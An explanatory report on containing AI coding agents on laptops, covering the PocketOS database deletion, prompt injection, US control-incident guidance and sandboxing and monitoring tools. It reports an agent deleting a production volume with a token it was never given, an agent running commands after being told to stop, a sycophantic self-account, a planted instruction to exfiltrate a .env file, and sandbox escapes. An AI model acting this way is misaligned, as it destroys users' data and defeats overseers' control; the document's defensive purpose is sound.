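# Isolating AI agents on laptops and workstations when they malfunction or go rogue

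## What an AI agent on an endpoint can do, and what isolating it means

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can choose and carry out actions to complete a task. Many agents now run on endpoints, which here means laptops and workstations. Coding assistants such as Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, for example, read a project's files, run commands, install packages and call internet services, sometimes for long periods while the user does something else.

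An AI agent on an endpoint can delete the wrong files, send private data to a stranger or use a password that nobody meant it to have. Isolating it means stopping it or cutting it off from whatever it could harm. Security teams have long been able to isolate a whole computer. Agent isolation aims to stop one agent while the device and its user keep working.

### The agent loop and the user's permissions

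A language model only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns that text into actions on the laptop. One turn of the loop runs as follows:

1. The user types a request. The harness combines it with standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools that the model may ask for.
2. The harness sends all of this to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers and not on the laptop.
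3. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a shell command, editing a file or calling a web service.
4. The harness compares the tool call with the permission rules in force, asks the user if those rules require it, and carries out the action.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns an answer without a tool call.

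A tool call turns the model's text into an action, so it is the last point at which anything on the laptop can refuse that action. The tool's result then adds whatever a file or web page contains to the model's input, next to the user's request. Microsoft warns in its documentation for Defender for Endpoint, its security software for company devices, that agents cannot reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions. A preview feature of Defender inspects the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs and the response afterwards. It does so through hooks, points where the harness lets outside software examine an action and block it.

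An agent on a laptop normally has all the powers of its user. Desktop operating systems attach most permissions to the logged-in user's account, and every program the user starts inherits them, as do any programs it starts in turn. When the harness runs a shell command, the operating system treats it as the user's own, so the agent can open the same documents, reach the same company network and overwrite the same files. The agent has these powers unless someone removes them, for instance by running it in a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces.

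Credentials extend an agent's reach beyond the laptop. Developers often keep tokens (strings of characters that grant access to online services) in ordinary configuration files. An agent that can read such a file can use the token, and the resulting request may not show whether a person, a script or an agent sent it.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. Crane, the founder, wrote the company's own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about thirty hours later.

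The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the cloud provider Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task, then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's programming interface. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, not counting the search for the token.

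Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, and writes that he did not know it could also delete storage. Railway's interface did not require confirmation. By his account, the backups were stored in the same volume and were deleted with it, leaving him with a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, people arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

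Railway's account partly differs from Crane's. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for the company, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, while its web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the same action. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a single workspace or project, and concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Abdelwahab also disagrees with Crane about the backups, writing that the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. Railway confirmed by email to the reporter of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that it had recovered the data, and it has since added the 48-hour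 delay to its API.

Each side has a stake in who gets blamed, and ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* notes that Crane was also criticized on social media. The sides agree that an agent working on someone's machine picked up a credential nobody had given it, and that the damage happened on a server elsewhere.

Written rules did not prevent the deletion. The agent had a standing instruction never to run destructive commands in git, the tool that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not strictly apply, although the agent later said it had broken it. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are advice, and that enforcement belongs in the token system and the programming interface. He also points to an earlier incident in which a Cursor user told the agent to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged the order and then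 ran more commands. That example is second-hand, but it is relevant to isolation because it suggests that an agent may keep acting after being told to stop.

### Malfunction, prompt injection and rogue action

An agent can do the same damage for different reasons. A malfunction is harm caused by error, such as a wrong inference, a misread instruction or an endlessly repeated action. For example, an agent has malfunctioned if it tries to delete old log files as asked but picks the wrong folder and deletes current ones.

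In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a project's documentation to answer a question. The page contains hidden instructions to read the local .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and tokens, and post its contents to an outside address. The agent may be working correctly throughout, in the sense that it carries out the instructions exactly as written.

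A rogue agent takes significant actions outside its task or permissions without instruction from the user, an attacker or anyone else. It need not be malicious. For example, an agent is rogue if it gets around an obstacle in an unauthorised way.

The PocketOS incident shows that a single action can be both a malfunction and rogue. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, which describes a malfunction. The action was also rogue, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or given it that token. The published accounts contain no sign of an injection.

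### The October 2026 key practices

The US government now defines uninstructed actions of this sort. The standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling them on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review. The document concerns AI agents in general, not hypothetical machines beyond human ability. Its full title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov explains.

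NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, and may serve to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. In a footnote, the agencies therefore count actions resulting from prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into the model as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

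The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident as usually understood, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network unprompted, but an unauthorised payment or an unauthorised message to an outsider can also be a control incident. The PocketOS deletion was very likely one too, since the definition depends on who instructed an action, not on whether it resulted from a mistake.

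The document is of limited help to a company whose staff use coding assistants. The agencies wrote it primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. Parnes (2026), a security company executive, objects in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves the victims of such agents exposed. Separate guidance from the NSA, CISA and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom does address organisations that use agent services. Much of the October advice still applies to laptops, including giving the agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and building the means to "rapidly block, contain,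 or terminate" its activity.

### Why the cause is unclear at first

The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is sound, but a responder can seldom apply it in the first minutes. The request that deleted the PocketOS volume, for example, reached Railway with a valid token and a valid command, and Railway's interface handled it as it would have handled one from an automated deployment script. Security software on the laptop could have recorded that a coding tool started a command under the user's account and that the command contacted a known cloud provider. Those records would be the same whether the agent had misjudged what the volume held, followed an instruction to delete it that someone had planted in a file, or correctly identified live data and deleted it anyway.

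Most of the evidence for telling these explanations apart is in what the agent read before it acted. To find a planted instruction, investigators have to search the prompts, files, web pages and tool results that entered the conversation, if the harness kept them. If the record has gaps, failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none.

Asking the agent is quicker, and Crane did so. The reply reads like a confession, but Live Science cautions that AI systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic toward their users. One would expect an apologetic explanation that accepts the questioner's view of events, whether or not it is accurate. The explanation can still suggest where to look. According to National Law Review's summary, the October practices call for humans to verify the key facts and for a cross-check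 by models from a different family than the one involved.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering dividing its general incident-response guidance by cause, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A responder with a misbehaving agent on a laptop may not know for hours which part applies, so the first measures have to work in either case. The cause matters more afterwards. After a prompt injection, responders need to look for an attacker and for poisoned content that other agents may also have read, while a malfunction may require only narrower permissions.

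### Host isolation and its poor fit

The established way to contain a suspect computer is host isolation. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs a small program on each device that records activity and can act on it. When an analyst orders isolation, the program blocks all of the device's network connections except its link to the security team. The computer stays on, so analysts can keep examining it and lift the block remotely once they are satisfied.

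Cutting the network connection suits an infected machine because malware often depends on reaching the attacker's server, and an intruder uses one compromised laptop to reach others. An agent differs from malware in that the user wants it there and it does its work in a different place.

Host isolation is too broad for most agent failures. The user loses email, video calls, shared documents and the company's internal systems because one program misbehaved. If the agent misread an instruction, there is no reason to suspect the rest of the laptop. The disruption also makes analysts slower to isolate the host, so isolation is a poor response to fast failures.

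Host isolation is also too narrow. Once the deletion request had reached Railway, disconnecting the laptop would have saved nothing, because the volume was on Railway's servers. An agent may also have started a job in a cloud account, changed the sharing settings on a document or passed a token to another service, and isolating the laptop doesn't undo or stop any of these. Host isolation doesn't reliably stop activity on the device either. If the model runs on a provider's servers, isolation stops the agent's loop because the harness can no longer get the model's responses. But a command that has already started can keep running, and a model that runs on the laptop doesn't need a network. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code that illustrates the risk, since a program can erase local files without a network connection.

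Isolating the host is still the right measure if an injected instruction led the agent to install unknown software, because the whole device is then suspect. It is also a reasonable fallback for a security team that cannot act on the agent alone.

### Levels of isolation, and the order of events

Several measures fall between doing nothing and disconnecting the laptop. They differ in how much they interrupt and what they leave running.

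| Level | What it does | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Block a call | Refuses one tool call before it runs | The agent, which may try another route |
| Pause a session | Holds the loop so that no new call starts | Commands already under way |
| End the agent | Closes the harness and the programs it started | Anything that can start the agent again |
| Bar its relaunch | Prevents the agent's program from starting again | Other agents, and jobs in the cloud |
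| Cut its network or model access | Refuses the agent's traffic to services or to the model | Local commands, and other programs on the device |
| Isolate the host | Cuts the device's traffic, except to the security team | Local programs, and jobs in the cloud |

Responders need not apply these levels in order and may well combine them, for instance by ending an agent and blocking its relaunch in one step. None of the levels cancels a token, so if the agent has copied a credential elsewhere, or an attacker has received it, the credential works until someone revokes it at the issuing service.

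Stopping the agent is therefore one step in a longer sequence: confine, observe, decide, stop, revoke, recover. At PocketOS, confining the agent would have meant keeping the domain token out of its reach, or blocking connections from the staging task to Railway's interface. Observing would have meant noticing that an agent with a staging problem was searching unrelated files for keys. The decision to step in, whether made by a person or set by a rule, would then have had to come in time to stop the agent before it sent the deletion request. Revoking the token afterward would have prevented only further deletions. Recovery came from Railway's backups.

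A person could not realistically have worked through that sequence in the nine seconds after the request went out. MeriTalk reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned more generally that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. On the laptop, only a limit set before the agent starts or an automatic check on each call can protect against a loss that quick.

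## Sandboxes that limit an agent before anything goes wrong

A sandbox sets an agent's limits before the agent starts work. A policy, usually written by the developer of the harness or a company's IT department, lists the files the agent may read, the folders it may change and the network addresses it may reach. The operating system checks requests from the agent's programs against this policy. Because the check happens outside the agent, the same limits apply even if the agent misreads its task or picks up a planted instruction.

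Some harnesses check file access themselves, which gives weaker protection. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and three similar systems. In all four, the code that checked file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who took over the text-processing code could therefore get around the check. Operating systems avoid this problem by leaving such checks to the kernel, the core of the system, which ordinary programs cannot alter. The researchers did not test coding agents, whose environments they regard as more tightly controlled.

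### One denied file read, step by step

Suppose a coding agent is working on a website and tries to read the user's private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. On a laptop with a sandbox, the attempt runs as follows:

1. The model returns a tool call for a shell command that prints the contents of the key file.
2. The harness compares the command with its own permission rules. Commands that only read files often pass without a question to the user.
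3. The harness starts a new process for the command, with the sandbox's rules attached before any of the command's code runs. Any program that this process starts inherits the rules.
4. The command asks the kernel to open the key file.
5. The kernel finds no rule that lets this process read that file. It returns an error, even though the file belongs to the user and the command runs on the user's behalf.
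6. The command prints the error and exits. The harness adds the message to the conversation, and the model reads it as the result of its tool call.

A harness that looks for suspicious shell commands examines the text of each command, so it might miss a short Python program that the model wrote to read the key instead. The kernel would still refuse the program because it examines which file the program tries to open.

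*Inside the Codex Sandbox* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that when the harness recognises that the sandbox has blocked a command, it can ask the user for approval, widen the policy and run the command again. Users need a way to do this because policies often leave out a file that the task requires. But the agent can then trigger a request to loosen its own limits, and the protection depends on how carefully the user reads that request.

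### Microsoft Execution Containers

Windows, macOS and Linux each have their own sandbox mechanisms, so a developer supporting all three has to learn each system's. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) provides a single policy format for all of them. An application gives MXC a command to run and a policy in JSON, a structured text format, and MXC translates the policy into rules for the operating system's own mechanism. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced a preview of MXC on 2 June, and the company released it for general use on 7 October.

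IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that developers have to build MXC into their own programs, so users cannot turn it on for every agent by installing an app or changing a Windows setting. According to the French technology site Clubic, the products that already support it include GitHub Copilot, Codex, OpenClaw and Replit, while Manus, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude Code are due to follow. Clubic does not list Cursor, the tool that deleted the PocketOS database, in either group.

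Even in a product that supports MXC, some of the agent's work may happen outside the sandbox. GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* states that Copilot CLI runs "most of the commands and tools" it invokes inside a sandbox. Older laptops may not be able to use these sandboxes, because MXC's process containers need Windows 11 version 24H2 or later with a recent update, and GitHub requires at least version 25H2 for Copilot's sandbox.

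MXC offers four types of container. Process containers are the lightest, and suit a coding agent that runs many short commands. On Windows they use AppContainer, which gives a process a restricted identity. Windows then requires permission for both that identity and the user, so even if the user can open a file, the process can't unless the policy grants access. On macOS they use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, in which the kernel checks a process's actions against a profile of rules. On Linux they use Bubblewrap, which gives a process a separate view of the file system containing only the listed folders, so files outside them don't appear to exist.

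Session containers, which exist only on Windows, give the agent a separate account with its own desktop and clipboard, so it cannot type into the user's windows or read what the user has copied. They suit agents that operate graphical applications or run for long periods. Windows can also record the agent's actions under its own account name, which helps investigators tell them apart from the user's.

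WSL containers run Linux software through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which many developers already use. The current version of the subsystem runs Linux in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so a program that breaks out of a container would reach the Linux system before Windows.

MicroVMs go further by running the agent's code in its own small virtual machine. A program called a hypervisor uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate this machine from the rest of the laptop. In its June announcement, Microsoft explained the interest in microVMs by citing research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. Microsoft's *Hyperlight Nanvix* describes one of the underlying technologies, which starts very quickly because it leaves out the operating system. Microsoft therefore had to add support for ordinary programs separately. MicroVMs were still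 experimental at the October release.

The more a container shares with the laptop, the more a failure can expose.

| Container | What it shares with the laptop | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The kernel and the user's own working environment | Anything the user can open, including saved tokens |
| Session | The kernel, and files open to every account | Shared files if permissions are loose, or the whole laptop if the kernel has a flaw |
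| WSL | Any Windows folders mapped into Linux | Those folders and other Linux work, and the rest of Windows after a further escape |
| MicroVM | The processor, the hypervisor and any folders passed in | Those folders, or the whole laptop if the hypervisor has a flaw |

A badly written policy can undo any of these separations. During the preview, Microsoft warned in the project's documentation that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". Its tools sometimes generated policies that allowed too much, which Microsoft promised to fix before wider release. IlSoftware.it suggests that users test a policy by creating a folder with no confidential files, asking the agent to write a report there, and then asking it to open a prepared file elsewhere that the policy should block.

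### A policy for one coding agent

Suppose a developer named Ana uses a coding agent on a Linux laptop to work on a shop's website. The agent may change files in the project folder, read the programming tools installed on the laptop, and reach two sites: one for downloading packages and one for documentation. Her policy might look like this, with file settings named as in MXC's format and a simplified list of network hosts:

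```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readwritePaths": ["/home/ana/shop"],
    "readonlyPaths": ["/usr"]
  },
  "network": {
    "allowedHosts": ["packages.example", "docs.example"]
  }
}
```

The agent then makes three requests while fixing the checkout page.

| Request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change `/home/ana/shop/checkout.js` | Allowed | The file is in the writable project folder |
| Read a cloud token in `/home/ana/.config` | Refused | No rule covers that folder |
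| Send a file to `upload.example` | Refused | The site is not on the list |

The policy does not need to forbid access to the token or the upload site, because anything it doesn't list is off limits. It also has no entry for the model provider, because in this example only the agent's commands run in the sandbox, and the harness contacts the model from outside it.

Small mistakes in such a list can stop legitimate work. In Docker's rules for its own sandboxes, for instance, an entry for a site does not cover its subdomains. If the same rule applied here and the package site kept its downloads at `files.packages.example`, installation would fail until Ana added that address. Many tools also need a folder for temporary files. MXC can log what a policy blocks or would block, which helps developers find such gaps.

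On Windows, the preview could not enforce this policy directly. Its documentation listed host filtering as not yet supported there, so a developer would have had to send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that could check each destination. The Windows version also did not support denied paths, so a developer who gave the agent access to a project folder could not use the policy to exclude a sensitive file inside it, such as `.env`.

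### Which management controls had shipped

Companies with many laptops need to set such limits centrally, because a policy that each developer can edit or switch off is hard to rely on. Microsoft had promised central controls, but several had not arrived when MXC reached general release. It said in June that teams could use Intune, its device-management service, to require MXC isolation. In July, Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) also described these controls in the present tense. In October, however, Clubic listed them as still to come, and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reported that Microsoft had left them for later.

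| Control | Status at the October 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Turn WSL containers on or off through Intune | Shipped |
| Limit WSL containers to software images from approved sources | Shipped |
| See a WSL container's activity in Defender for Endpoint | Shipped |
| Require the sandbox in GitHub Copilot | Available through Copilot's managed settings |
| Impose company limits on process containers through Intune | Announced |
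| Separate the agent's actions from the user's through Entra, Microsoft's identity service | Announced |
| Monitor agents and restrict one of them through Agent 365, Microsoft's agent-management service | Announced |

Microsoft (2026) wrote on 29 June that administrators could already use Windows group policy to restrict the sources of WSL container images, and that Intune support would follow within weeks. Intune support had arrived by 30 September, according to Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026). Defender for Endpoint can also link a container's processes, files and network connections to the Windows laptop it runs on, so investigators do not have to examine the two separately.

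GitHub (2026) announced in June that companies could set and enforce sandbox policies for Copilot through Intune or a similar service. If a company requires the sandbox, users cannot disable it with a command-line option, although the company can permit exceptions. These settings apply only to Copilot. Until the Intune limits on process containers become available, developers of other MXC applications choose the policies for those applications.

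The Agent 365 control matters most for isolating an agent that has already misbehaved. Clubic reports that security teams will be able to limit a compromised agent's access while the employee keeps working, which host isolation cannot do. A company should confirm that this feature has shipped before planning its response around it.

### Sandlock's fixed rules and runtime decisions

A policy like Ana's is fixed before the agent starts, but the right limits can change as a task proceeds. Installing packages requires the internet, for example, but running the project's tests afterwards may not. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents an open-source Linux sandbox in which the kernel enforces the rules that can be set in advance, and a small supervisor program makes the remaining decisions while the agent's command runs.

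The fixed rules use two Linux features that do not require administrator rights. Landlock limits which folders a process can read or change and which network ports it can use. Seccomp blocks unneeded system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel. Once Sandlock has loaded these rules, the kernel applies them without involving the supervisor, so they add almost no delay. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not run on older kernels, where its protection would be weaker.

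The supervisor handles questions such as which internet address a program is trying to reach. If the policy names particular hosts, a connection proceeds like this:

1. The program asks the kernel to connect to an address.
2. The kernel pauses the program and notifies the supervisor.
3. The supervisor copies the address from the program's memory and compares the copy with the allowed list.
4. If the address is on the list, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using its copy. Otherwise the program receives an error.

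The copy prevents another part of the program from replacing the address between the check and the connection, which could happen if the supervisor approved the address and let the program connect by itself. When Sandlock cannot make a decision without such a gap, it refuses the request.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a task. When it detects the test program starting after an installation, it can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng caution against treating a program's name as a security barrier, because hostile code can rename a tool or copy what it does. The supervisor can use the name to decide when to tighten the rules, but the kernel's limits on files and connections are what contain the program.

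Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access, while another can use the network but cannot open the data. An injected instruction that reached one stage would gain only that stage's permissions. The separation is incomplete because the first stage passes its output to the second, and that output could contain something harmful. Developers also have to divide the task sensibly, because Sandlock enforces whatever split they choose.

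The measurements suggest that a sandbox can be fast enough for everyday use. On a machine with a modest six-core processor and 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Docker, a widely used container system, took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same small command. The difference adds up because an agent can start dozens of commands a minute. Without administrator rights, Docker takes about 300 milliseconds to start each command, according to the paper, so starting forty commands would take 12 seconds. Sandlock would add 0.2 seconds in total.

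Once a program was running, Sandlock had little effect on its speed. The Redis database handled about 75,000 write requests a second with or without it. The typical round trip for small messages sent through the supervisor rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. A call to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second, so an agent's user would not notice the delay.

There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether a process could read a forbidden folder or connect to an unlisted host, and all ten gave the expected result. The checks show that the rules work as designed, but they didn't test whether a skilled attacker could break out. The design also assumes that the Linux kernel and the supervisor are sound. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM for hostile code from many users on one machine.

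### OpenShell and Airlock

OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents in a sandbox, puts more of the checking outside the agent's reach. A small program called a broker runs beside the agent, intercepts its network requests and forwards them to a supervisor in a separate environment. The supervisor checks each destination and opens the connection if the policy allows it. It can hold the real passwords and tokens and add them only to approved requests, so the agent never has them. Landlock limits which files the agent can access. On Windows, Nvidia has built OpenShell on MXC.

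In an ordinary OpenShell installation, the agent and the supervisor still depend on the same host system. Agents and researchers got past boundaries of this kind in 2026. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, therefore puts the supervisor and the agent in separate virtual machines. Both are confidential virtual machines, so the processor protects each one's memory from the other and from the rest of the computer, including its operating system.

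The agent's virtual machine has no network connection or disk of its own. It can reach files and the internet only through two channels to the Airlock machine. One carries web requests, which the supervisor on the other side checks before making the connection. The other carries file requests, which Airlock checks against a list of permitted paths. The processor's firmware prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with anything else, which would create a third channel.

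This design assumes that the agent may take over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel. Landlock would then be useless, because the agent would control the kernel that enforces it. The Airlock machine would still check every file and network request and keep the real credentials. The agent receives only placeholders, which the supervisor replaces with the real credentials when sending an approved request.

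Airlock can also keep a record that the agent cannot erase. It sends descriptions of file operations and connections to an online ledger where entries can be added but not changed. A new encrypted web connection waits until its entry is in the ledger. If an attacker takes over the Airlock machine, the live protection fails, but investigators can still read what the ledger received before the takeover.

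The researchers timed this arrangement with OpenClaw on twelve tasks, running each six times. The average task took 91.4 seconds with Airlock, 7 per cent longer than the 85.7 seconds it took when OpenShell and the agent shared one virtual machine. Most of that time was spent waiting for the model. Work on the computer itself took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Adding the ledger raised the average task time to 95 seconds. Large data transfers between the two virtual machines ran at less than half the speed of transfers within one.

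These figures are approximate. The agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and tasks that mainly used the disk even finished slightly faster with Airlock. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. They also imitated the necessary processor features on a small development board because they could not buy a processor that had them.

Airlock is not an option for today's laptops because it relies on the Confidential Compute Architecture, a security feature of Arm processors. The paper reports that no commercial processor with this feature was available at the time of writing. The future platforms it names, Nvidia's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt, are server processors. Most Windows laptops use Intel or AMD chips, and the researchers say that adapting the design to those would require the manufacturers' cooperation.

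A laptop version would also need a different way to share hardware. In the prototype, the Airlock machine took control of the board's network interface and a section of its disk. A person working on the same laptop would also need the network connection, and would want the agent to edit files already on the main disk. For now, the design better suits servers that run highly capable agents on risky tasks. OpenShell already gives laptops a weaker form of the design's central idea, which is to keep the checks and the credentials where the agent cannot reach them.

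### What a sandbox leaves open

No sandbox can detect whether an agent is misusing its permissions. Under Ana's policy, the agent could delete every file in the shop project without breaking a rule. If the project folder contained a password, the agent could also upload it in a package to the permitted package site. Airlock has the same limitation and explicitly excludes misuse of authorised online services from its protections.

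A sandbox might have prevented the PocketOS deletion, depending on its policy. The agent could still have read the token if its file was in the project folder. If the staging task needed Railway, the sandbox would have had to allow connections to it, and a rule based only on the site's name could not have distinguished a deletion from a harmless query.

Sandlock can apply finer rules to web requests, such as allowing a program to fetch data from a site but not to send any. It can apply these rules to encrypted traffic, which is now the norm, only if the programs in the sandbox accept a special certificate that lets Sandlock read their requests. Some services receive all their commands at the same address and in the same form, so these rules cannot separate dangerous commands from safe ones. As Crane argued after the PocketOS deletion, the service itself has to make that distinction.

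Programs outside the sandbox can also act on what the agent produces. If Ana runs the finished website from her usual terminal, the agent's code has all her permissions and none of the sandbox's limits. An automated build system or a colleague's laptop may run the same code later. Ana can reduce the risk by running the project's tests inside the sandbox and reading the agent's changes before using them elsewhere.

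## What security software can see an agent doing

Since a sandbox cannot detect an agent misusing its permitted access, a security team also needs records of what the agent does. It can get them from five sources: hooks in the harness, process and file records from EDR software, network inspection on the laptop, a gateway between the agent and the services it uses, and the logs of those services. Only some of these records arrive early enough for the team to prevent harm.

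### Hooks and Defender's runtime protection

The harness pauses at a hook, sends another program a description of what is happening, and waits for a response. The description names the tool and its inputs, so the security software does not have to infer the agent's next action from the laptop's behaviour.

Microsoft uses hooks at three points for Defender for Endpoint's runtime protection, the feature that inspects AI agents:

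1. When the user submits a prompt, Defender receives its text.
2. When the model requests a tool call, Defender receives the request before the harness carries it out.
3. When the tool finishes, Defender receives the result. The tool has already run, but Defender can still stop the agent from acting on an instruction hidden in what came back.

pisinger, in *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, examined how this works on a Windows machine with GitHub Copilot CLI. At each hook, Copilot ran a small Defender scanning program and allowed it 12 seconds. The command first looked for the scanner on the disk and did nothing if the scanner was missing. The protection therefore depends partly on the harness. If a harness carries on when a check times out or returns nothing, the action goes ahead unexamined. pisinger read the hook configuration and watched the scanner start, but did not test whether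 Defender blocks an attack.

In block mode, Defender stops the action, notifies the user in the agent's window and through Windows, and sends the security team an alert. In audit mode, it raises an alert but lets the action continue, so a hijacked agent can still do damage. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few devices and reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, because frequent false alarms would interrupt legitimate work in block mode.

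Runtime protection entered public preview in June 2026 with support for two agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. In its announcements for the November Ignite conference, Microsoft's *defender news* described it as generally available on Windows. The announcement marks that claim with an asterisk, so companies should check which conditions apply to them. A setup guide by Appel, who blogs about Microsoft security, still calls the feature a preview. The guide and Microsoft's announcements together give these supported agents:

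| How Defender inspects the agent | Supported agents |
|---|---|
| Hooks | Claude Code, Copilot CLI, the Copilot app, Codex CLI, Claude Desktop in Code mode, and the Copilot and Claude Code extensions for the VS Code editor |
| Network traffic | OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop, ChatGPT Classic, and ChatGPT Desktop in Chat mode |

Microsoft announced support for Codex CLI in its August 2026 news, which covers July's releases, but Appel's list omits it. Cursor appears in neither source. Microsoft lists Cursor among the agents Defender can discover on a laptop, so a security team may know an employee has Cursor without being able to inspect its tool calls this way.

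The feature mainly looks for prompt injection. When an agent misreads its task, there is no planted instruction to find, and its tool call may look like any other. This kind of scan would probably not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, even if Defender had supported Cursor. Other software can use hooks to apply broader rules. Cisco's *What is DefenseClaw?* describes one such tool, which can pause risky actions until a person approves them.

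### Process and file records

EDR software records which programs start, the commands that started them, and some of their file and network activity. It gets this information from the operating system, so it does not rely on the harness to provide it. It can also stop a program that matches known malware or behaves suspiciously.

An agent's harmful actions often look ordinary. As pisinger points out, the agent may be an approved program, and the tools it runs may be ones developers use every day, such as PowerShell, git or curl. Microsoft (2026) warns that a manipulated agent may stay within its permissions throughout, which makes the manipulation hard for traditional controls to detect. The EDR record shows that a command ran, but usually not the prompt or web page that led to it.

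EDR records are also incomplete. Defender lets companies collect more than its default events, but Microsoft caps each collection rule at 75,000 events per device in 24 hours, and an agent searching a large project can quickly open thousands of files. A security team therefore needs to check whether its software records reads of credential files, because a theft may begin with a read and change nothing on the disk.

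### Network inspection on the laptop

Some agents have no hooks that Defender can use, but Defender can still inspect the traffic between the agent and the model in transit and check it for prompt injection. This traffic contains the user's prompts, the results of earlier tool calls and the model's next requests.

Software that inspects a program's encrypted traffic usually needs the program to accept a special certificate. Sandlock has this requirement. Some programs use certificate pinning, accepting only certificates chosen in advance. Appel notes that Defender cannot inspect agents that do this or that use HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol.

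A security team can learn about an agent from network records without reading the contents of its traffic. Before connecting to a site, a laptop normally looks up the site's address through the domain name system (DNS). The security company CrowdStrike uses these lookups to find computers running OpenClaw, according to its *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent*. The lookups can also reveal which outside models OpenClaw may be using, but not what the agent did.

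### Gateways

A company can also route its agents' traffic through a gateway that can inspect requests from many laptops and refuse some. The gateway runs on a server, so an agent on a laptop cannot alter it by changing local files. CrowdStrike's gateway was in early testing on 1 September 2026, and the company announced its general release on 3 November.

A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it. Microsoft's Agent 365 has a gateway for tool calls, and in April Microsoft introduced a preview feature that lets Defender check those calls before they run (Microsoft, 2026). According to Trent, the check applies only to calls that go through Microsoft's own Work IQ service or through tools the customer has registered with Agent 365. A shell command that a coding agent runs on a laptop does not pass through that gateway.

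An agent might also connect directly to a model provider, perhaps with a key it found in a file. To prevent this, a company has to block direct connections and allow only connections to the gateway. A sandbox's network rules can do that for programs inside it.

### The logs of online services

Cloud providers, code repositories and other online services often log the requests they receive, typically recording the time, the action and the account or token used. Security teams usually get these entries after the service has acted, so the logs help them investigate and stop further damage but seldom prevent the first harmful request.

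This log is valuable evidence because the service writes it itself. Parnes recommends that companies learn what each agent's activity normally looks like in such logs and set alerts for departures from it. He criticises the October key practices for leaving out the tokens and accounts through which an agent acts on other systems. The monitoring layers they name are the model, the harness, the host and the network.

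These logs can also expire before anyone knows to look. Parnes says they are typically kept for 90 days, and reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

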